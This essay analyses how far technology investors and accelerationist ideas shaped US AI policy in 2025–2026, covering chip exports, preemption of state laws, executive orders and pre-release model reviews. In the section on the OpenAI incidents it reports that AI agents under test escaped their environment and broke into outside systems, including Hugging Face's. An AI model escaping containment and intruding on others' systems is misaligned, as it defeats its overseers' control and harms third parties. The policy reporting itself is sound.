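Even as czar, Sacks did not control AI policy alone. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, overruled him on who would host the July 2025 event where Trump presented his AI plan. Sacks had wanted "All-In" to be the only host, and the podcast had asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Wiles did not object to the plan itself, but two people told The New York Times that she did not want the administration to appear to endorse the podcast, so she insisted on a second host. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and that "All-In" lost money.

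Officials concerned with national security disagreed more seriously with Sacks. In May 2025 he negotiated the deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the Emirates. Some White House officials feared that China, which has close relations with the Emirates, would get access to the chips. Sacks argued that America would win if the whole world used its technology, and that export bans only helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. In July he and Huang made this argument to Trump, who cleared Nvidia to sell chips to China before the meeting ended.

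Both sides of this dispute wanted America to stay ahead in AI but disagreed about whether selling chips would help. Andreessen's manifesto and the e/acc posts do not settle that question, so accelerationist ideas alone cannot explain the decision. Sacks was also not the only official involved. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign chip sales was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The populist wing of Trump's movement opposed the investors from the start. Krishnan's appointment in December 2024 set off a public quarrel over visas for skilled foreign workers, which technology companies want and many of Trump's supporters oppose. When Trump took the companies' side, his former strategist Steve Bannon called Musk, Sacks and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy "sociopathic overlords".

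By late 2025 Bannon was attacking the AI policy itself. He wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the risks were better understood. He told NPR that opening a nail salon in Washington involved ten times more regulation than AI did. Bannon objected less to Sacks's investments than to what he saw as Sacks's poor judgement, and he went to Mar-a-Lago to lobby against him.

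The populists delayed Sacks's proposal to act against state AI laws. The White House shelved it the first few times he raised it, but Trump signed an order on the subject in December 2025.

### Advisers in other governments

Some other governments have taken advice from investors and AI executives who share parts of the accelerationist agenda, but there is no solid evidence that anyone who used the e/acc label gained an advisory post in one. In Britain, the investor Matt Clifford wrote the government's plan for faster adoption of AI, published in January 2025, and then advised the prime minister on it for about six months. But he had helped to organise the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, so he does not fit the movement's division between accelerationists and "doomers". In France, the generative AI committee that the government set up in September 2023 included Arthur Mensch, the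 head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of warnings about human extinction. Both had professional reasons, independent of e/acc, to favour open AI development.

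## What changed in AI policy from January 2025 to April 2026

Between January 2025 and April 2026, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, allowed more exports of AI chips and tried to stop states from regulating AI. Technology investors had asked for much of this, and some of their friends and former colleagues worked in the White House. But the investors' influence may not explain these changes, because presidents often do what their supporters want for reasons that have little to do with those supporters.

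### How to tell whether the investors caused a policy

The investors deserve credit for a policy if three things are true:

1. They asked for it before the officials had committed themselves to it.
2. They could reach the people who made the decision.
3. The result differs from what other pressures on those people would have produced.

A policy that matches an investor's request is weak evidence that the investor influenced it. The White House received more than 8,700 submissions when it asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, according to TechTarget, so almost anything in the plan would match somebody's request. Access is also easy to show, because Sacks and Krishnan had offices in the White House. Most claims of influence fail when they have to show what would have happened without the investors, which requires a guess.

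The investors' share of the credit for a policy is (p − q) / p, where p is the chance of the policy happening with their help and q is the chance without it. If a Republican president was 95% likely to adopt a policy with their help and 90% likely without it, their share is about 5%, however hard they lobbied. If their help raised the chance from 20% to 80%, their share is 75%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the formula shows that a popular policy is poor evidence of anyone's influence, because it would probably have been adopted anyway.

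The first test is also limited because it depends on published requests, and investors may have made earlier ones in chat messages that have disappeared.

### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. It was item (ggg) in a list of orders he revoked that day, according to the legal database CounselStack.

Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, before the investors asked for it. He also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* presents both promises as a defence of free speech. Five months later, the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules* reported that Jacob Helberg, a founder of the Hill and Valley Forum, and his associates were preparing an order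 to dismantle Biden's rules and planned to push for AI grants and contracts that could benefit many in their group. The Republican Party platform of July 2024 repeated Trump's promise to cancel the order and added support for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

The repeal of Biden's AI order changed less than either side suggested. Agencies had already finished much of the work the order gave them. Fortune (2025) reported that the major provision still in force before the repeal required companies building the most powerful models to share details with the government. Some supporters of the repeal struggled to explain what it achieved. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told reporters that the order was too long but would not name anything harmful in it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

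Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and placed no duties on AI companies. Trump told his science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto, to write an action plan within 180 days. The three also led the review of what agencies had done under Biden's order. The order gave Sacks, an investor, a formal part in writing AI policy from the administration's first week.

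### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The summit succeeded the 2023 meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's closing declaration.

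Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four priorities: keeping American AI the world's best, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and helping workers. Andreessen had argued for the first two in 2023, and the third answered a standard Republican complaint. The fourth fits poorly with the views of the e/acc founders, who have no particular loyalty to humans, including human workers.

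Vance also warned that when a large company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Andreessen made this "Bootleggers" argument in his first essay on AI. Vance could easily have learned it from investors, since he had been one himself, and Fortune (2024) reported before the election that ties to Silicon Valley opponents of AI regulation had influenced his views. But economists had made the argument for decades, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had long defended "permissionless innovation," an idea that the institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* finds in the speech.

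Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit that shared e/acc's aims, formed to oppose what its *About Us* page calls "the escalating panic around AI". In March it urged the government to stay out of AI treaties and to leave any agreement that did not suit American policy. The government had taken a similar step a month earlier, so the group cannot claim credit for it.

### A new name for the safety institute

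In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said its standards would no longer limit innovators, though the institute had never had the power to enforce standards.

Lutnick kept the institute's staff testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, though he could have closed it. Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) had given him arguments for closing it, dismissing much AI safety research as "rigged experiments". His decision was closer to what Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that favours AI regulation, had recommended in March. It wanted the institute to keep the White House informed about dangerous capabilities and to evaluate foreign models. In September CAISI published an evaluation of models from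 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found them less capable and less secure than American ones.

The new name pleased people who disliked the word "safety", and most of the work survived. It probably survived because a national security argument appealed to officials who had no interest in the worries of effective altruists.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, Trump presented *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House document with more than 90 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. He signed orders the same day on faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI and federal agencies' purchases of "unbiased" models.

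a16z had sent its own recommendations in March. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, summarised them for the public. The firm got some of what it wanted:

- **Open models.** The firm asked for continued support for them, and the plan encourages companies to release them.
- **State laws.** The firm wanted the federal government to lead in regulating AI models and the states to police harmful conduct. The plan goes part of the way. It advises agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money, but also says that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws.
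- **Computing power for start-ups.** The firm proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute. The White House preferred to build on an existing programme, the National AI Research Resource, which had begun as a pilot under Biden.
- **Copyright.** The firm wanted confirmation that developers may train models on copyrighted works. The plan leaves this out, though Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they used.

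The investors had better access than most people who answered the consultation, since Sacks was one of the plan's official authors. But Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, had come from a research centre, not an investment firm.

The plan also includes measures that safety researchers had asked for. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan's stated reason is that unpredictable AI is difficult to use in high-stakes national security work. The plan supports better methods of evaluating models and directs CAISI to examine the most capable ones for security risks. The Federation of American Scientists had earlier called for federal work on interpretability,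 and Americans for Responsible Innovation praised this part of the plan.

By the same three tests, those groups also deserve little credit. They asked first, but the military would want to understand its own AI systems even if no safety group existed.

### Chip exports

In his last days in office, Biden issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before it took effect, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle had attacked the rule in January. In March, Google asked for "balanced" export controls, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Also in March, Alliance for the Future argued that friendly countries would turn to China if they could not buy American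 technology.

Policy on AI chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the Commerce Department effectively blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Trump lifted the block in July, after Huang and Sacks had argued for allowing the sales. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

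The third test gives a clearer answer here. Most China policy advisers in both parties wanted tighter controls, and the Action Plan recommends better enforcement and ways of checking where chips end up. In his first term, Trump tightened restrictions on Chinese technology companies, most notably Huawei (Ritchie et al.). Without Huang and Sacks, he would probably have kept the H20 block. But Huang sells chips and was asking for permission to sell more, so his success is good evidence of business influence and very weak evidence of e/acc influence.

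### The ten-year moratorium

The investors' most important goal was preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws or stops states from passing them. It was also the goal that met the most resistance. Preemption mattered to them because state laws on AI were multiplying. There was one in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025 state legislatures were considering 781 more bills.

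Others had raised the idea of a temporary ban before a16z did. Thierer proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024, modeled on earlier federal laws that had protected the young internet from special taxes. A bipartisan House task force discussed a moratorium that December. On 4 February 2025, in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) cited the task force's report and presented a16z's case for a moratorium. He argued that large companies can employ hundreds of lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, while some start-ups have no full-time lawyer. He also thought a moratorium would leave states free to regulate later, once people knew more about AI.

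In March, Google and OpenAI also called for preemption. OpenAI complained that state laws risked "bogging down innovation", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). On 3 April, Thierer put his proposal to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). In May, the committee wrote a moratorium into Trump's main tax and spending bill.

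The House version would have stopped states from enforcing nearly any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It went further than a16z's published request, because Perault wanted states to remain free to police harmful uses. It also set no federal rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214, so the vote did not measure support for the moratorium itself. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

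The Senate was using a procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority, instead of the usual 60 votes, if everything in it affects the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of broadband money, so states that took the money could not enforce their AI laws. This made the moratorium eligible for the bill but gave its opponents a second complaint, that rural states would have to choose between internet connections and protection from AI.

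Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Some disliked the federal government telling states what to do. Others wanted to keep particular laws, especially those protecting children from harmful chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Steve Bannon and other populists saw the ban as a gift to big technology companies. Effective altruists and AI safety groups also opposed it, but they had far less influence over Republican senators than Republican governors did.

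Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was decisive. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. But the exceptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics warned that this condition could make the exceptions meaningless. She abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

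*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing AI systems, takes the vote as a sign that Congress was not ready to remove the states' authority over AI.

The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. After Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters knew they would lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Probably somewhat less than half the Senate actually supported it.

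Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn. Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025, and House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December after many of the same Republicans objected.

### The order of December 2025

Trump then acted alone. On 11 December he signed Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order, so Trump told his officials to put pressure on the states in five ways:

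- **Lawsuits.** Within 30 days the Attorney General had to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **A list.** Within 90 days the Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws.
- **Money.** States on the list would lose access to broadband funds not meant for building networks, as far as the law allowed. Agencies also had to consider adding similar conditions to other grants.
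- **Federal rules.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceiving customers overrides state laws.
- **A bill.** Sacks and Kratsios had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The FTC's part rests on the unusual argument that a company deceives its customers if a state makes it change an AI's truthful answers, for example to avoid discrimination. Federal law forbids such deception and overrides state law. A court would first have to accept that the answers were true and that changing them was deceptive. An FTC policy statement cannot settle either point.

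The other methods have weaknesses too. TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, had already argued that the FCC has no authority to preempt state AI laws. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling counts against the claim that state laws interfere with interstate trade. It let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. Courts may also question whether the president can attach a condition to broadband money after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that condition. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that the order does not change the general rule that preempting state laws requires an act of Congress.

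Sacks's influence is clearer in this order than in any other measure. It mentions his post six times and gives him a part in almost every step. The populists had delayed his proposal, Congress had twice refused a similar one, and many Republican governors opposed it, so a president without an adviser like Sacks might well have dropped the idea. The order also repeats a16z's claim that differing state laws are particularly hard on start-ups. But Google and OpenAI also wanted preemption, and the complaint that state laws force "ideological bias" into AI came more from Republican politics than from investors.

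The investors' opponents won concessions. Trump told Sacks and Kratsios not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or how states themselves buy and use AI. He also promised a national framework that would respect copyright, which is hard to reconcile with a16z's request on training data.

### What the order had achieved by spring 2026

The order did not stop states from passing laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December, and major laws in California and Texas took effect on 1 January 2026. California's is SB 53, the lighter bill that Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that Trump's order singles out,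 was due to take effect on 30 June.

Companies therefore had to prepare for several sets of state rules without knowing how long they would last. This was arguably worse for a start-up than either a national standard or a settled set of state laws, because the start-up had to pay both for compliance and for legal advice on whether it needed to comply.

The order may have discouraged state legislators, though the effect is hard to measure. White House officials also directly pressed state Republicans, including Doug Fiefia in Utah. But legislators could reasonably doubt the threat to their laws, because the administration had to win in court before it could remove any of them.

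The debate over preemption then returned to Congress. The week after Trump signed the order, a16z offered lawmakers a handful of ideas for federal legislation, The Daily Upside reported. By spring the White House had published its own national framework. a16z released a policy discussion of the framework that covered preemption, children's access to AI, data centres, jobs and copyright. The moratorium's supporters had wanted to discuss far fewer topics in 2025. By the end of April, Congress had not passed a preemption law, and Sacks had left his White House post.

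### Who asked first

The table uses the earliest public request known for each measure, so it cannot show what people asked for in private.

| Measure | Earliest request from investors or accelerationist groups | Others who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Helberg's associates, spring 2024 | Trump, December 2023; Republican platform, July 2024 |
| Vance's rejection of AI safety as a theme, February 2025 | Andreessen's essay, June 2023 | Free-market think tanks such as R Street |
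| End of Biden's chip export rule, May 2025 | Alliance for the Future, March 2025 | Nvidia and Oracle, January 2025; Google, March 2025 |
| Safety institute renamed but kept, June 2025 | None known | Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted it kept, March 2025 |
| Chip sales to China, July and December 2025 | Sacks, while in office | Nvidia; most China policy advisers opposed them |
| Support for open models, July 2025 | Andreessen's essay, June 2023 | Meta; Biden's Commerce Department advised against restrictions, July 2024 |
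| "Unbiased" AI in federal purchasing, July 2025 | Sacks, December 2024 | Republican platform, July 2024 |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | a16z, February 2025 | Thierer, May 2024; House task force, December 2024; Google and OpenAI, March 2025 |

The investors were the first to ask in only two rows, on AI safety and open models, and neither measure changed companies' legal obligations. A politician, a think tank or a large company had usually been the first to ask for the measures with more legal force. The investors contributed to those by continuing to press for them from inside the government.

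### Where policy departed from e/acc

If e/acc had guided the administration, it should have left markets alone outside AI too. It often did the opposite.

Trump imposed broad tariffs in April 2025, as the Republican platform had promised. The tariffs conflict with Andreessen's manifesto, which praises comparative advantage, the standard economic argument for free trade. They also make it harder to build AI quickly, because they raise the price of steel, electrical equipment and other data centre inputs.

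In September 2025 Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee is especially hard on "Little Tech". A start-up that wanted to bring in ten engineers would owe $1 million, which is trivial for Google but could be a large part of a young company's first funding round.

The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and its share of Nvidia's sales to China worked like a tax Congress had never voted on. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme that gives technology companies access to federal scientific data. The Genesis Mission fits Andreessen's essays fairly well, since he had wanted the state as a partner against China, but the Intel stake looks more like the "statism" he listed among his enemies.

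Trump's order on "unbiased" AI is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's 2023 warning that a small elite would decide what AI may say. The order does not restrict private users, but it has federal officials judge whether a model is neutral enough for the government to buy. Companies seldom want to train a separate model for the government, so those judgments could also shape the models everyone else uses.

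The provisions on interpretability and evaluation depart less from effective accelerationism, since at least one of its founders, bayeslord, had found work on alignment acceptable. They conflict more with Alliance for the Future's view that there is no real evidence of AI's dangers.

### Would any Republican president have done the same?

There is a good case that the investors made little difference. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Thierer called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's order, and Republicans usually cancel Democratic regulations when they can. In February 2019, more than three years before the first e/acc post, Trump launched the American AI Initiative to promote the technology (Grant, *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority*). The traditional business lobby also backed him. Richards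 (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, strongly supported the Action Plan and objected to conflicting state laws.

This argument is convincing for the repeal of Biden's order. Any Republican who won in 2024 would almost certainly have repealed it, and most would have published some plan for beating China in AI.

It is much weaker for preemption. Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor who ran against Trump for the Republican nomination, opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws and proposed new AI rules for his own state. Blackburn and the 17 governors were Republicans too. As president, DeSantis would probably not have signed the December order and might have vetoed any moratorium Congress passed.

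But comparing Trump with a different president doesn't show how much his advisers mattered. If Sacks and Andreessen had stayed out of politics, Trump would still have heard from Google, OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce, and Huang could still have asked him for permission to sell chips. Without the two investors, the December order would probably have changed more than the chip sales, because Huang had his own access to the president and far more money at stake.

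Trump's first term offers a rough comparison, since he was the same president with mostly different advisers. In both terms he promoted AI and avoided new rules for companies. He did not try to override state AI laws in his first term, but very few existed then. The difference in China policy is the hardest to explain by changed circumstances. He restricted China's access to American technology in his first term, but in his second, when AI chips mattered far more, he let Nvidia sell China some of the best ones.

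## How events in 2026 tested the accelerationist agenda

For most of his first fifteen months back in office, Trump could oppose AI rules with little political harm to himself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that his officials spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security, and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Their attitude changed after April 2026, when a new model showed how much AI could help hackers. In 2025, the investors had mostly wanted what Trump already wanted. The months after April 2026 are a better test of their influence because he then had reasons to do things they opposed.

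### Mythos and the 90-day review

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that Bullock says has an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it can work out how to exploit software flaws, which greatly reduces the time hackers need for an attack. Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of such flaws. Software companies have to fix each one, and their customers have to install the fixes, before attackers with a similar model find the same flaws.

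In the 2024 podcast in which he and Andreessen endorsed Trump, Ben Horowitz said governments should act once "things start happening that do need regulation", as quoted by Techdirt. He compared rules for future models to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build an uncontrollable one that went 500 miles an hour. By that standard, the case for rules was stronger with Mythos than with earlier models, because its abilities already existed.

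In May, the White House considered examining the most capable models before their release. Basu calls this the first serious challenge to the policy Sacks had helped build, which treated China as the overriding threat and gave little weight to catastrophic risk. Officials planned a 90-day review. Sacks and industry leaders warned that this was a very long time in frontier AI, and that the wait could slow American companies while China caught up.

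Their objection has some force. If a company finished a new leading model every four months, a 90-day review would take up three-quarters of the time before the next one, and a 30-day review only a quarter. But the review could run alongside the company's own tests, so the real delay might be shorter. A shorter review also gives defenders less time to install fixes, and a rural hospital may need weeks to install just one.

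Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, according to The Washington Times (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump disliked "certain aspects" of the order and had reportedly taken calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed a narrower version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

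### The order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June, is mostly about defending computer systems. It gives the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share information about software flaws and fix them. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. Andreessen had recommended much the same in 2023.

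The part on new models gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
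4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

A further clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for that language. The clause only stops officials from citing this part of the order as their authority for licensing. They could look for authority elsewhere, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

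| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Draft that Trump dropped, May 2026 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Early access to models | Early access to models |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No, according to The Washington Times | No |
| Length of government review | None | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Apparently a wider range than in the final order | Those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold |

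Trump's order requests access to the model itself before its release, which Biden's did not. But developers can refuse, and the tests cover only cyberattacks, while Biden's definition also included evading human control and helping with biological weapons.

An anonymous source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models, while others were pushing to make the testing compulsory. The source may have wanted to make Sacks look powerful, but the reports of his calls to Trump support the account. By then, Sacks had been out of his White House job for two months.

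Sacks does not deserve all the credit, because the president was not keen on the earlier version either. If, for example, there was a 50% chance that Trump would have weakened it anyway, and objections from Sacks and the companies raised that chance to 90%, they would be responsible for about 44% of the change (the 40-point increase divided by 90).

The investors also had a partial setback in June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new order did not mention overriding state AI laws, keeping "woke" AI out of federal agencies or creating a national reporting standard. All three had been White House priorities six months earlier.

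### Complaints about delayed releases

Critics complained that officials were using the voluntary review to hold back new models. On 29 June, less than four weeks after Trump signed the order, Techdirt ran a headline saying that he was "shutting down AI". The order's wording had led Davis Wright Tremaine to ask whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

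A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice because the government has many other ways to hurt a company that refuses. It buys AI, controls exports and decides which companies to investigate. A developer also can't be sure whether a new model needs reviewing, because the threshold is classified. If officials ask for more time, the developer has little protection, since the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

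It is hard to tell how many releases officials have delayed, or for how long, because the tests are secret and the access agreements are confidential. A company may also blame the government for a delay it needed for its own reasons.

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, blamed the investors for this, saying they had trusted a man who makes promises to whoever is in front of him and then does something else. Sacks blamed the leading AI companies, which he accused in September of demanding an approval process.

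Advocates of AI safety had helped make testing before release a familiar idea, but the White House acted on it only after a company built a model that could find thousands of software flaws. Trump's order put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge. The deregulators' share of the blame is clearer, because they kept the review voluntary and therefore informal. A law could have set a deadline for the government's decision, required officials to give reasons and let companies appeal. The order does none of this, so companies could end up with something close to licensing without the usual safeguards.

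In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill to license advanced models would, in effect, formalize what the administration was already doing. If they are right, the clause that Sacks and Baasch won in June had not achieved its purpose.

### The OpenAI incidents and Coxon's warnings

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). OpenAI took responsibility five days later and said it had intentionally left some safeguards off during the test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)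 that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before their release. His staff must have started writing it earlier, so the incident did not prompt the bill, though it helped him argue for it.

The alarm grew in early September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his warnings about AI safety spread through Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described this as an unusual show of unity.

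Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Advocacy groups sometimes help whistleblowers find reporters and choose when to speak, but such help would not show that Coxon was insincere or wrong, just as careful publicity for Andreessen's manifesto does not refute it. Whether AI is dangerous depends on what the models can do, and the OpenAI incident was stronger evidence of that than any resignation.

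Trump took Sacks's side. In mid-September, he called Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a live interview at the "All-In" podcast's summit and told a friendly audience that the fear of an AI catastrophe was a "hoax". Basu reports that people at AI companies worried that warnings about catastrophe would start to sound like opposition to Trump, and that AI safety would become another partisan issue.

The investors may have encouraged Trump to say this, but they probably did not change his mind, since he had already resisted stricter rules in May. About a week later he announced that he would appoint a new AI czar. Gold wrote that the administration's usual defence was that the leading companies could police themselves. That claim was harder to believe after OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's tests.

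Congress did not act quickly either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and hire outside auditors. The investors' network opposed rules of this kind, but that may not explain the delay. Only a few per cent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, and many members are away campaigning in the autumn of an election year.

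### Sacks's case for liability

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow the development of the most capable models. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had also asked for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process. Sacks replied that they could slow down without government action. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and accused them of wanting to form a cartel. He thought that market pressure and product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, already disciplined them. He also questioned METR's independence.

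Sacks had reason to be suspicious, because if the two leading companies slowed down together and newcomers needed government approval, the leaders could keep their position without improving their products. Andreessen made this "Bootleggers" argument in his June 2023 essay.

But he overlooks why the companies might need help. Suppose two rivals would each earn $20 billion next year if they kept up their pace and $18 billion if both slowed down. If only one slowed, it would earn $8 billion and the other $30 billion. Both might give up $2 billion for safety, but neither would want to slow down alone. They would need an agreement, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. A court might accept safety as a justification, but the companies couldn't be sure of that.

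Liability has real advantages. Officials do not have to predict which models will be dangerous, and a careful company pays less than a careless one. It also fits a16z's principle that governments should punish harm and leave development alone. It works less well for the dangers that Mythos made vivid:

- The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attackers used.
- A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so damages do little to deter a disaster that costs more than that.
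- Damages come after the harm.

Constantin points out that Europe chose liability too. From 9 December 2026, European law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim does not have to prove the company was negligent. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

Product liability in America is also mostly state law, so relying on it would leave much of AI policy to the states, which Sacks had tried to prevent in 2025. And some of the investors' allies had opposed liability when it was proposed. One of the main objections to California's SB 1047 was that Meta might have to pay for harm other people caused with its models.

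### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Trump met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies. He announced the Super Intelligence Force the following week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) reported that the force's job is to coordinate his administration's approach to AI, and that it is named after the term Trump had begun to use for the technology.

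Jay Clayton, a lawyer and the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance used to be a venture capitalist and Bessent ran a hedge fund, but all four now hold full-time government posts, and neither leader comes from the technology industry. The choice of leaders suggests that Trump now sees AI partly as a matter of security and consumer protection.

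At the beginning of December 2026, the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. Annual external audits had been one of the main requirements of SB 1047, the California bill that a16z and Y Combinator helped to defeat in 2024. The new demand came from the administration of a president whom Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed.

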